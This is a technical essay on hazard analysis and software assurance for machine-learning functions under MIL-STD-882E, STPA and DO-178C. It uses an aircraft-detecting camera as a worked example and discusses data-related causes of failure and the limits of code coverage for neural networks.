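The matrix looks like the one for risk, and people can easily confuse them. An index of 1 means that the software could do a great deal of damage if it were wrong, so the program should put more work into checking it. It doesn't mean that the software is dangerous or the design is unacceptable. A companion guide, Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), explains how to carry out the software requirements.

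A program that can't finish the required work may still be allowed to use the software. The program manager has to decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that an official can accept the risk at the level shown in the right-hand column of the last table. This matters for machine learning because, under MIL-STD-882E, if nobody can analyse a network's code, that gap counts as a High risk and a senior official has to decide whether to accept it.

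Once the work is done, an optional table in the appendix rates any defect found by how many independent safeguards would remain if the defect occurred. For a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, the risk is High with no safeguards left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. This suits a learned function fairly well, because the analyst needs to know what would stop a collision if the network missed a glider, but not how often it will miss one.

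### The aircraft-detecting camera, rated twice

The camera is meant to prevent a mid-air collision in both uses. Such a collision could kill people, so the severity is Catastrophic in both, and only the control category differs.

When the camera feeds a cockpit display, the pilot is still responsible for looking out of the window and deciding whether to turn. If avoiding a collision doesn't depend on the display, the software is Influential and its index is 3. If the output instead goes to a flight computer that turns the aircraft without the pilot, the software is Autonomous and its index is 1.

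| | Warning on a display | Automatic avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Control category | Influential | Autonomous |
| Software criticality index | 3 | 1 |
| Analysis | Requirements, architecture | Requirements, architecture, design, code |
| Safety-specific testing | In depth | In depth |
| Risk recorded if the work is incomplete | Medium | High |
| Users' representative must agree to that risk | No | Yes |

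The same network, with the same weights, now needs an analysis of its design and code. Giving the pilot an override button might move the software into the Semi-Autonomous category, but that alone wouldn't remove the requirement, because the index for a Catastrophic mishap is 1 there too.

Analysts could disagree about how to rate the warning display. One who expects pilots to stop looking out of the window could call it Semi-Autonomous, because that category includes displays whose failure will "allow, or fail to prevent" a mishap. That would give the display an index of 1, the same as automatic steering. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a paper from the US Navy's weapons laboratories, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) treat Redundant Fault Tolerant as the best possible category for software that supplies safety-critical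 information about a Catastrophic hazard. On their reading, the display's index can't be better than 2, and the display would need several independent backups to get that rating.

The standard's wording doesn't settle the matter. It describes Influential software as giving "safety-related" information, and it defines "safety-related" as involving only Marginal or Negligible mishaps. Yet the criticality matrix has a cell for Influential software and a Catastrophic mishap. The definition of a Semi-Autonomous display also assumes that the time available does not exceed the time the operator needs to respond, which is presumably the reverse of what the drafters meant. Three careful analysts could give this display three different indices for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

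Analysts using the ordinary risk matrix must also decide how much credit to give the pilot. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), which sets local rules for an Air Force test organisation, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical tasks at between 0.001 and 0.1. Under these rules, if an analyst relies on a person as a main safeguard, the mishap's probability can't be rated better than level C. On the matrix in MIL-STD-882E, a Catastrophic mishap at level C is a High risk. A pilot's lookout could therefore reduce the work required on the camera's software while leaving the overall risk at High, the top of the scale.

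### What the index leaves out

Suppose two teams each developed a network for the steering version. One team collected images in every season from forty airfields, had two people check each label, and confirmed that the network's confidence is low for unfamiliar scenes. The other trained its network mostly on computer-generated aircraft pasted onto summer skies. When shown a snowfield, this second network outputs "no object" with high confidence. Both networks have an index of 1, and each finds 99% of the aircraft in its own team's test set.

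Nagy and Sivapragasam found that a function gets the same severity, control category and index whether or not it contains machine learning, and they saw no gap in that part of the method. That seems right, because the index measures how much is at stake. Two bridges that carry the same traffic should get the same inspection even if one is badly built, since the inspection should reveal that.

The method fails at the inspection. Both networks could have the same requirements, architecture, design and code, and differ only in their data. Only testing would reveal the difference, and only if the testers thought to include snow. Green cites a list of causes of such failures by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School, which includes wrong labels, corrupted data, missing scenarios, too few rare examples, and training towards the wrong measure of success. An analyst could complete every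 task for index 1 without looking for any of these causes.

Nagy and Sivapragasam try out their ideas on a fictional program that has a weakness of this kind. Two robots deliver hazardous packages and recognise the recipient from the side. Handing a package to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap, but the developers have plenty of synthetic training images and only some real ones. Replacing all the synthetic images with real photographs might make the robots much safer but wouldn't change the index.

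The code analysis required at index 1 may in practice be too easy to complete for a learned function, although Nagy and Sivapragasam think full analysis would probably be impossible. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and a competent reviewer can check it like any other program. The review would find a memory error, but it wouldn't show whether the network can recognise a white glider against cloud. One contractor could honestly report the code analysis as complete, while another with an identical network reported it as incomplete and recorded a High risk.

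Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend giving a learned function less control until better methods of analysis exist. Developers should first ask whether conventional code could do the job. If it couldn't, they should document whether a person or a conventional system could check the function's output. If neither could, they should describe the function's weaknesses and the source of its training data. They aim to reach the Redundant Fault Tolerant category, where a Catastrophic mishap gives an index of 2 and the program no longer has to analyse the code.

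For the camera, this would mean that the pilot confirms each turn and other sensors provide independent protection. This is sensible advice, but two light aircraft closing head-on can leave the pilot less than half a minute to respond, and a pilot who confirms every suggested turn without looking adds no protection even though the category has improved. Index 2 still requires an analysis of the design, and Nagy and Sivapragasam list the question of what that could mean for a network that its own developer only partly understands.

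Independence is also harder to judge for learned components. Two cameras with separate computers and power supplies can still fail together if their neural networks were trained on the same images. Both may miss the same glider at the same moment, and an analyst who counts them as two independent safeguards will rate the risk too low.

A revision could therefore keep the severity categories, the control categories and the index, and rewrite the list of tasks required at each index level. It would need tasks for the training data and for inputs unlike that data, with more work at index 1 than at index 3. It would have to specify what counts as analysing a network's design and code. It should also treat shared training data as a common cause of failure, as engineers already treat a shared power supply.

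### The 2021 draft and its AI index

The Air Force's materiel command, which is responsible for the standard's text, drafted revision F in January 2021. According to Green, the cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking" and said that software hazard analysis had for years wrongly assumed that software is deterministic. The complaint about the guidance was fair, but the explanation was weaker, since networks with frozen weights can be deterministic too.

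The draft brought machine learning into the software assurance process and defined some safety tasks for contractors. It was also going to include a separate AI criticality matrix and an Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index, but these and the level of rigor for AI were still being developed.

A separate index might not help. If it combined severity with control, it would give the same result as the software index. If it also included data quality, it would mix up how much checking a function needs with how well its developers have done so far. A developer who claimed to have excellent data might then qualify for less checking before anyone had confirmed the claim. The plans Green reports from August 2023, which included level-of-rigor tasks for AI and a plan for managing safety data, look more promising.

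### The working group's three options

On 10 February 2021, within weeks of the draft, the Pentagon's standardization officials decided to set up a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group. The group could recommend adopting an outside standard, cancelling MIL-STD-882E, or revising it with material from other standards and guides, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

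The Department of Defense working group first looked for a replacement for MIL-STD-882E among outside standards, because US law requires federal agencies to use them where that is lawful and practical. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 candidates and listed ten elements that a replacement must have. These included analysis of hardware, software and people together, a compatible risk matrix, formal acceptance of risk, a hazard log, and text that could be binding in a contract. None of the ten mentions learned behaviour or training data, so a standard could have met all of them without improving on MIL-STD-882E for machine learning.

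The group fully evaluated only one candidate, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010A, and rejected it in December 2022. It had no mandatory risk matrix, did not require anyone to accept a risk before the system exposed people to it, and gave too little guidance on hazard analysis. Its language wasn't contractually binding, and the department would have had to buy copies. Borrowing from other standards also presents difficulties. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, which draws on the car industry's safety measures, acknowledges that the two standards' risk levels don't directly align.

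The Defense Standardization Council wanted more evidence before giving up on outside standards. In March 2023 it told the group to ask standards bodies whether they could write or adapt a suitable standard, and to list the gaps in MIL-STD-882E. The group began the list in May and expected it to take two or three months. By October 2024, DeLuca and Vega had reported 62 gaps, each with a priority and a suggested correction, and six meetings to review them. They don't break down the total, so it's unclear how many of the gaps concern machine learning. If the council approved a revision, the Air Force would produce version F in increments and then decide what to leave for a version G.

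One change did go through quickly. The Secretary of Defense's plan for reducing civilian harm required an update to MIL-STD-882E by the end of September 2023. The Air Force finished its draft in June, and the department issued Change 1 on 27 September. It adds a definition of civilian harm and requires programs to identify any requirements for reducing it, but it contains nothing on AI. The department can evidently amend the standard in a few months when it has a deadline and a narrow subject. (Machine learning would take longer, since engineers don't yet agree on the tasks.)

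### The Army's adapted risk assessment

In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel argues that technology is moving faster than regulations can, and that local initiatives are needed in the meantime. Mutuel works in the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which must certify that equipment is safe before soldiers receive it.

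The office sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. The lowest level assists a person, the next cooperates or collaborates with one, and the highest makes decisions itself, which a person may or may not be able to override. The office expects to receive every type except those that nobody can override. The camera with a display would be near the bottom of this scale, and the steering version with a pilot's override would be near the top. This scale is finer than the software control categories but measures much the same thing.

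The larger addition is a set of seven safety concerns spread over the life of a model:

- which data affect safety, and what hazards they contain
- whether training covers the situations that matter for safety
- what limits to put on pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller
- whether testing is independent of training
- whether validation is comprehensive
- how the system is kept to its operational domain
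- whether experience in service leads to a new look at the risk

An analyst following this list would probably find the difference between the two imaginary networks, either in the first two items or during validation. The last item depends on the units that receive the equipment to monitor it and report what they see.

The office adds System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards. STPA looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. For the steering camera, an unsafe action could be failing to turn, turning when there is no need, turning too late, or straightening out too soon, all of which can happen without a malfunction. Mutuel fits STPA into the eight elements of MIL-STD-882E, where it helps identify hazards and generate requirements and test cases. The office tried STPA on a planned family of Army aircraft and found missing interfaces between systems. Mutuel describes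 such methods as a way forward but "not a complete solution".

The Army's approach supplies much of what the level-of-rigor table lacks, but it is more a list of concerns than a set of tasks an auditor could check off. The office has begun updating its software safety regulation to cover AI, and it lists machine learning and civilian harm as subjects for revision F.

### Where the standard is now

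As of June 2026, GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of engineering standards, still listed version E with Change 1 as active and current. Its document history begins in 1969 and contains no revision F. The Arnold complex's rules, dated 1 May 2026, also cite version E with Change 1. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering*, a 2025 web page, describes the working group as still updating the standard and calls it imperative to develop the discipline further to deal with autonomy and AI. The group has made no recommendation public since the 2024 briefing.

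Other military organisations have filled some of the gap. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (October 2022) advises aircraft programs on how to adapt their airworthiness requirements when AI supports a safety-critical function. It is based mainly on the military handbook of airworthiness criteria rather than on MIL-STD-882E.

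Local rules can also change what a rating means. MIL-STD-882E lets organisations tailor its matrices with approval, and the Arnold Engineering Development Complex has reduced the four risk levels to three. It generally treats a Serious risk as Medium, so the head of a group or division can accept it. If the Serious risk comes from the software assessment, the complex treats it as High, and its commander has to decide whether to accept it.

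## Which steps of hazard analysis a standard should require

The tables in MIL-STD-882E are for rating hazards that somebody has already found. If nobody on the team thinks of a white glider over a snowfield, that hazard is never given a severity or an index, and no official signs for it. The standard describes a series of analyses for finding hazards, but a contractor has to carry out only those named in the contract. A common standard would need to make some of these analyses compulsory and specify what they involve for functions learned from data.

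### The usual sequence

Safety engineers usually start with a rough list of hazards and analyze them in more detail as the design develops. The last column below applies each analysis to the aircraft-detecting camera.

| Analysis | What engineers examine | Questions about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | The concept, before a detailed design exists | In which scenes would a missed aircraft be dangerous, and can anyone collect images of them? |
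| Functional | Each function, and what follows if it is absent, wrong or late | Does this function have to be learned, and could a person or ordinary software check it? |
| Subsystem | The inside of one subsystem | Are the images, labels and training objective right for the task? |
| System | The connections between subsystems | What will the tracker do if detections come and go? |
| Operating and support | The people who use and maintain the system | Will pilots stop looking out, and who will notice that the scenery has changed? |

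Engineers assign the severity, control category and criticality index during the functional analysis. Green would have them look at the data set earlier, in the preliminary analysis, and then use the functional analysis to justify which data the program acquires. The timing matters because collecting and labelling images is slow. If a team doesn't learn until its operating analysis that a squadron will spend the winter in Alaska, it may already have spent its budget on pictures of farmland.

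### Causes before and after deployment

Bonnie Johnson's list of causes, which Green reproduces, has eleven that arise before deployment and nine that arise after. Most of the eleven concern data. For example, training never adjusts the weights for gliders at dusk if the training images contain none, and it adjusts the weights towards the wrong answer if tired annotators label distant gliders as birds.

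A wrong training objective is harder to spot. Suppose one image tile in a thousand contains an aircraft, and training maximizes the share of correctly labelled tiles. A network that always outputs "no object" would score 99.9% but never detect an aircraft.

After deployment, the main cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. An analyst should probably assume that the model will perform worse in use than in testing. Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, that this is necessarily true because any data set represents the world incompletely. That claim is too strong, since a team could fill its test set with unusually hard images. The analyst also has to ask how large the drop could be, whether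 an adversary could cause it, and how anyone would know that the data had gone out of date.

An attacker can act at either stage, by altering what the camera sees or by planting altered images in the training data. Overreliance belongs mostly to the second stage. Kroll and Berzins point out that people who supervise automation are often ineffective, because they mistake which mode it is in, tire of alarms or lose skills they no longer practise. An analyst who adds a pilot as a safeguard therefore has new causes to examine.

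Johnson lists overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely to handle new cases, as a post-deployment cause of hazards. Its effects appear after deployment, but it arises during development, and only the developers could have prevented it. A hazard log for a learned function should therefore record both when each cause arises and when its effects would appear.

### The Navy's trial

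The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity funded a trial that applied the functional and subsystem analyses to learned functions. Nagy, Sivapragasam and their co-author Loren Edwards used the fictional delivery program with two robots, and based its technology on real naval research. A mission planner chooses the robots and routes. Trucks carry the robots part of the way, and the robots then walk using GPS until a neural network takes over near the recipient. Another learned function synchronizes the two robots. The recipient won't wait for a late package, so a robot that arrives second might hand its package to somebody else.

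In the functional analysis, the team first gave each function a point if developers built it from approximated data, such as simulations, and another if they built it from a sample of the possible cases. A function with at least one point was an "AI Type" function. The team added only three columns to the ordinary form, for the score, the reason conventional code wouldn't suffice, and the reason the function needed its autonomy.

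The team then applied the subsystem analysis to one function of the mission planner, a statistical classifier that sorts situations into five classes using 17 attributes. They chose a simple classifier to keep attention on the questions rather than the algorithm. The usual hazard table still worked, but they had to add two groups of questions about the data. The first group is about corrupted messages reaching the function: whether corruption would create inputs that the training data lack, whether developers could get enough examples of it, and whether those examples would be realistic. The second is about whether training inputs arrive in the same form as inputs in service, for example as a single image or as readings from several sensors.

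This is useful evidence that the existing forms have nowhere to record problems with data, but weak evidence that the new questions find more hazards, because the team invented both the program and the questions and had not finished building the program when it published. The scoring rule is also so broad that a standard that adopted it would treat a lot of ordinary software as AI. In later work, Bruce Nagy applies the rule to an algorithm that uses an average speed and to a decision tree built from expert advice.

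### Fourteen tasks for the level of rigor

The trial led to fourteen tasks that could fill the gap in MIL-STD-882E's level-of-rigor table. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) explains how to write them into a contract. The slides Nagy presented with the paper assign the tasks to five stages of development.

| Task | Requirements | Architecture | Design | Code | Test |
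|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the function counts as AI | x | | | | |
| 2. Justify using AI | x | | | | |
| 3. Justify the function's autonomy | x | | | | |
| 4. Review good practice in AI development | x | x | | | x |
| 5. Compare training data with operational priorities | x | x | | x | |
| 6. Set the mix of primary and back-up attributes | x | x | | x | |
| 7. Review how the team generates data | x | x | | x | |
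| 8. Set aside random test data before developers use them | x | | | | x |
| 9. Tabulate missing and sparse data | x | | x | | x |
| 10. Count each kind of right and wrong answer | | | x | | x |
| 11. Measure the trade-off between misses and false alarms | | | x | x | x |
| 12. Balance underfitting against overfitting | | | x | | |
| 13. Carry out the subsystem hazard analysis | | | x | x | x |
| 14. Review good practice in algorithm development | | | x | x | x |

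Task 5 is the Training Set Alignment Test. Experts rank the attributes that matter most in operation, and the team separately ranks them by how often they occur in the training data. Comparing the two rankings gives a score out of 10, which is 8.3 in Nagy's example with 17 attributes. For face recognition, a low score could indicate that few training images show variations in noses.

The test gives an auditor a number to check, but a team could get a good score with thousands of wings photographed in July. The score also depends on the experts' ranking, so a group that ranked differently would get a different score from the same data. Nagy suggests it might be reasonable to expect a score above 5, or perhaps 7.5, which is too vague for a pass mark.

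Task 9 covers incomplete inputs. Data are "missing" when a sensor goes wrong, for example by reporting a ship at 1,000 knots, and "sparse" when the sensor works but has nothing to report. For each class, the developers tabulate how many training examples they expect, how often the most important attributes appear in them, and what success rate they expect when some attributes are absent. They also note whether any class has far fewer examples than the others. This is probably the most auditable of the fourteen tasks, because the developers commit to expected values at the requirements stage and compare them with actual results later.

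The number of tasks a program does depends on which of five levels of confidence applies. At the highest level it does all fourteen tasks, and at the lowest only the first four. The subsystem hazard analysis is not required from the third level down. If a program matched these levels to the criticality index, the camera with a cockpit display, which has an index of 3, would need checks on its data but no subsystem hazard analysis.

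Nagy concedes that no task prepares a model for inputs that nobody anticipated. The services also haven't agreed on a common set of tasks. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each service's test authority sets its own thresholds for evidence, and that no joint standard determines which test methods are valid.

### Hazard analysis of the data

Green goes further and lists new analyses of the data set itself, including a data hazard assessment and a data failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). FMEA is an old method in which engineers list every component, the ways it could fail and the effect of each failure. Green cites a 2023 proposal by Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert that safety engineers work with data scientists on hazard analysis of data sets.

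For the camera, one row of a data FMEA could list the label as the component and "glider labelled as bird" as the failure. The effect would be that the network learns to ignore distant gliders, and the remedy would be a second annotator. Other rows could cover duplicated images, wrong timestamps or a corrupted file.

An FMEA starts from a list of parts, however, and missing images aren't on any list. The team needs a separate check that starts from the operational design domain. It could divide the permitted conditions into, say, three kinds of light, five kinds of ground and four kinds of aircraft, which makes 60 combinations, and count the images in each. A zero under "glider, snow, low sun" would then be visible before anyone trained a network. Somebody still has to think of snow when choosing the categories. (The draft aviation standard has data requirements of its own.)

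### STPA on the steering camera

The analyses so far look for things that could be wrong with a part, including its data. STPA, the method that the Army's safety office tried, starts from how the system is controlled. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it, and her *STPA Primer* (2013) explains that it is based on systems theory, while older methods are based on reliability theory. STPA has four steps, which could go as follows for the camera that steers the aircraft.

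The team first lists losses, the outcomes that stakeholders won't accept. Here they are death or injury (L-1) and loss of the aircraft (L-2). The team then lists hazards, which in STPA are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. These include the aircraft coming closer to another aircraft than a set minimum distance (H-1) and flying too close to the ground (H-2). Another pilot's failure to look is not a hazard, because the designers can't control it.

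In the second step, the team draws the control structure. Commands run downwards, from the pilot to the flight computer to the control surfaces, and feedback runs upwards. Each controller has a process model, which is its internal representation of what it controls. The camera, network and tracker provide the feedback for the record of nearby traffic in the flight computer's process model. A missed glider therefore appears in the analysis as an error in that record, so the team asks what else could correct it.

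The team then takes every control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Way of being unsafe | Example for the flight computer | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | It commands no turn while another aircraft is on a collision course | H-1 |
| Provided | It commands a descending turn at 300 feet | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It commands the turn when too little time remains to avoid the other aircraft | H-1 |
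| Too long or too short | It ends the turn before the two flight paths have separated | H-1 |

The pilot is a controller too, and could unsafely override a correct turn because no other aircraft is visible from the cockpit.

Finally, the team works out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur or why a correct one might have no effect. Suppose the network detects a small glider in only every third image, and the tracker confirms a track only after detections in two successive images. The tracker then never confirms the glider, and the flight computer never commands a turn. The network and the tracker both meet their specifications, provided the network's average detection rate over all aircraft is high enough. The team must therefore choose the tracker's rule using the pattern of the network's misses as well as their average rate, a requirement that neither a code review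 nor a test of the network alone would produce.

This last step depends most on the analyst's imagination. Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, to keep new practitioners from getting stuck and to help reviewers find gaps.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tests whether STPA carries over to AI by applying it to a sepsis warning for premature babies that uses linear regression, an insulin controller that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and image generators used for storyboards. STPA's four steps worked in all three cases but needed adapting, for instance because developers of opaque models can't fully describe how the controller decides. The paper also extends the analysis to the development process, including the people who choose the training images. It doesn't compare STPA with a rival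 method on the same cases, so it is stronger evidence that STPA can be used on AI than that STPA is better than other methods.

### Whether reliable parts make a safe system

Leveson's central claim is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The tracker example shows why it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because a camera that misses one aircraft in ten does no harm in closed airspace with no other aircraft.

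*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the claim to machine learning through a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a trailer crossing the road. US investigators found that Autopilot was not designed to identify a crossing truck, and that the car's design let the driver rely on Autopilot too much. A list of broken parts would have explained very little about the crash. Dobbe instead asks whether a controller has a goal that includes the safety limits, can act on the process, can observe its state and has an adequate model of it. The car couldn't observe the trailer properly, and the driver apparently had a wrong model of the car.

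Dobbe also distrusts using low probabilities to express safety. Training optimises a single measure, which can lump together many dangerous situations that no one has listed. Engineers should therefore expect the model to fail and examine the safeguards around it.

Engineers who use failure-based methods can reply that judging a safeguard requires numbers. Suppose two camera systems each miss 1% of aircraft. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same aircraft one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If they were trained on the same images and always miss the same aircraft, they both miss one in 100. STPA could lead a team to notice the shared images, but the team would need measurements and a fault tree to determine whether the second system is worth having.

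A recent comparison partly supports both sides. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment of the Loviisa Nuclear Power Plant*, applied STPA to a backup cooling system in Finland. The existing FMEA covered 27 components with 40 failure modes, and STPA identified all of them. It also described operator errors in more detail than the FMEA. But Koivisto saw little benefit for the extra time, found no built-in way to rank the many scenarios, and thought FMEA was probably better for identifying which components matter most. Operators open the system's valves and start its pump by hand, with no automated control. STPA's advantage should be larger where software makes decisions, so this result is a poor guide to its value for the steering camera.

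The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas, makes the stronger claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, and others are more cautious. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* concludes that FMEA and STPA concentrate on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security in autonomous maritime systems* describes earlier comparisons with mixed results. Two on autonomous ships favoured STPA, one on mobile robots favoured it but recommended using the other method too, and one on automatic braking found advantages and disadvantages in all four methods it tried. A standard shouldn't make engineers choose between STPA and the older methods, because STPA can't supply failure rates, and low failure rates can't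 prove that a system is safe.

### Whether analysts find the same hazards

Consistency requires that competent analysts reach similar results, and there is little evidence that they do. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) measured how well analysts agreed with their own earlier results when they repeated an analysis. STPA identified the most risks of the three systems-based methods tested, but its reliability and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the other two did no better. Agreement between different analysts is a harder test, and the methods are unlikely to do much better on it.

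Koivisto's analysis shows how such differences arise. The number of scenarios depended on how far the analyst merged similar causes. Koivisto also classified "connects wrong water source" as an error of timing or order, but another analyst might have chosen the "provided" category. Ranking depends just as much on who does it. *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA study of a radiotherapy machine, prioritised scenarios by their interest to the local hospital department and warned that the ranking couldn't be extended to other departments.

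Language models now make it less work to repeat an analysis. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool and ran it with models from five vendors. The models listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The tool creates a blank for every combination of controller, control action and way of being unsafe, and the model must fill it or explain why it doesn't apply, so no model can skip a combination by accident. Much of any difference between models on the same system must therefore come from the control structure each one drew, or from how readily it marked combinations as not applicable.

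Tetteh and colleagues also found that agreement is hard to measure. When their tool compared items by identifier, it reported total disagreement between analyses that merely used different names for the same controllers. Matching by meaning instead of shared words raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of item. A study that counts matching hazards could greatly understate or overstate how much two analysts agree, depending on the matching rule.

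### What to make compulsory

A standard could keep the five usual analyses and require the data hazard analysis before the program pays for most of its data. It should require STPA for learned functions that could contribute to a death or a permanent disability. Requiring STPA everywhere would be hard to justify, since *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive and notes that developers of machine-learning software often lack the expertise. If a team relies on redundancy or on a failure rate, the standard should also require a fault tree or FMEA that treats shared training data as a common cause of failure.

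To make results more consistent, the standard could prescribe a fixed list of data causes and the system of blanks that Tetteh and colleagues use, with a written reason for each blank left empty. An auditor could then see what an analyst had considered. The form wouldn't help the auditor notice a controller missing from the diagram, because it would contain no blanks for that controller. Two analysts should therefore draw the control structure separately and settle their differences before either fills in the form. A language model might serve as a third analyst at little cost, although models trained on much the same text may leave out the same things.

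## What DO-178C demands, and which demands a trained network cannot meet

Civil aviation, like the US military, analyses hazards first and then uses the results to decide how much work the software needs. DO-178C lists that work in far more detail than the level-of-rigor table in MIL-STD-882E. An engineer can therefore check a learned function against each objective and find which ones it cannot meet.

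### From aircraft hazards to a software level

Engineers apply two SAE documents before DO-178C. Under ARP4761, which covers safety assessment, they list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and classify the effect on the aircraft and its occupants. Under ARP4754, which covers aircraft and system development, they use the severity of those effects to set the DAL. As LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* explains, they then allocate the DAL to the hardware and software that perform the function. The software team therefore doesn't choose its own level.

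The counts of objectives below come from Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools for such software.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

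"With independence" means that someone other than the person who produced an item must verify it. The level sets the amount of work, not a failure rate, although regulators also set failure-rate targets for whole systems. EASA expects applicants using DO-178C to meet every objective for the assigned level, so a Level C project that meets 61 of 62 must still justify missing the last one.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe an imaginary system that uses a camera and a neural network to recognise signs beside runways and taxiways. The same network can have different levels depending on how it is used. If it only reads the signs out to a pilot, who can also see them, a failure is Minor and the level is D. If it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, they suggest Level C. If it guides an aircraft that taxis itself,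 the level is B or A, depending on the type of aircraft.

The civil method accounts for the pilot when rating severity, while MIL-STD-882E does so when assigning the control category. A military analyst rates a mid-air collision as Catastrophic whether the aircraft-detecting camera warns a pilot or steers, and changes the control category instead. A civil analyst considers what happens if the display fails while a pilot is looking out, and may rate that failure as less severe. Both methods require less work for a display than for a camera that steers, but two safety files on the same camera could record different severities.

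### From requirements to code and tests

The software team first writes high-level requirements, which specify what the software must do. It then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. Traceability links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The team can follow these links from the requirements to see whether it has left anything out, and from the code to find anything that no requirement calls for.

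Suppose an ordinary program decides when to warn a pilot about traffic. The high-level requirement is to warn when confirmed traffic is less than 30 seconds away. A programmer writes this:

```
if (confirmed && (seconds_left < 30 || test_mode))
    sound_warning();
```

The symbol `&&` means "and", and `||` means "or". The `test_mode` switch is left over from workshop trials, and no requirement covers it. Testers work from the requirement, so they write the first three tests in this table.

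| Test | Confirmed | Under 30 seconds | Test mode | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All three tests pass. Structural coverage then measures how much of the code they exercised. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and test 1 achieves that. Decision coverage also requires the whole expression in brackets to come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 achieve.

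Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show this for `confirmed`, and tests 1 and 3 show it for the time limit. No tests show it for `test_mode`, so the coverage is incomplete and the team has to find out why. Test 4 would complete the coverage because it differs from test 3 only in the switch, but no requirement justifies that test. The team must either write a requirement for the switch or remove the switch from the code. This is how coverage analysis finds unintended behaviour in ordinary software.

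### Why full coverage says so little about a network

Most of the code that runs a neural network looks something like this:

```
sum = bias;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    sum += weight[i] * input[i];
output = (sum > 0) ? sum : 0;
```

The code multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a starting value (the bias), and replaces a negative total with zero. The program runs this code many times for each image, using different weights. The code has only two decisions: whether the loop has finished and whether the total is positive. One photograph of an empty sky will almost certainly produce both outcomes of each decision. Because each decision has a single condition, doing so also achieves full MC/DC, the most demanding coverage measure in the standard.

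Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that one test case can give 100% coverage. The result would be the same if somebody replaced all the weights with random numbers, or if the network had been trained only on summer skies instead of on forty airfields in every season. A Collins Aerospace presentation (2023) concludes that structural coverage of a network can't detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

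Researchers have proposed measuring how many of a network's neurons a set of tests activates. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel list such measures as possible replacements, but say they need further study before anyone can match them to assurance levels. A test set could activate every neuron without including a glider over snow.

### Where traceability breaks

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* places the gap between requirements and lines of code. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is more precise. Engineers can still trace the code to the definition of the trained network's layers and weights, but they can't trace that definition to the higher-level requirements. In ordinary engineering, a designer derives each detailed requirement from a broader one and can explain why it is there. The FAA says "those links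 are broken" in a learned system.

A requirement might be to detect a light aircraft at two miles. Training adjusts the weights together to reduce the total error on all the images, so no weight corresponds to that requirement or to any other single requirement.

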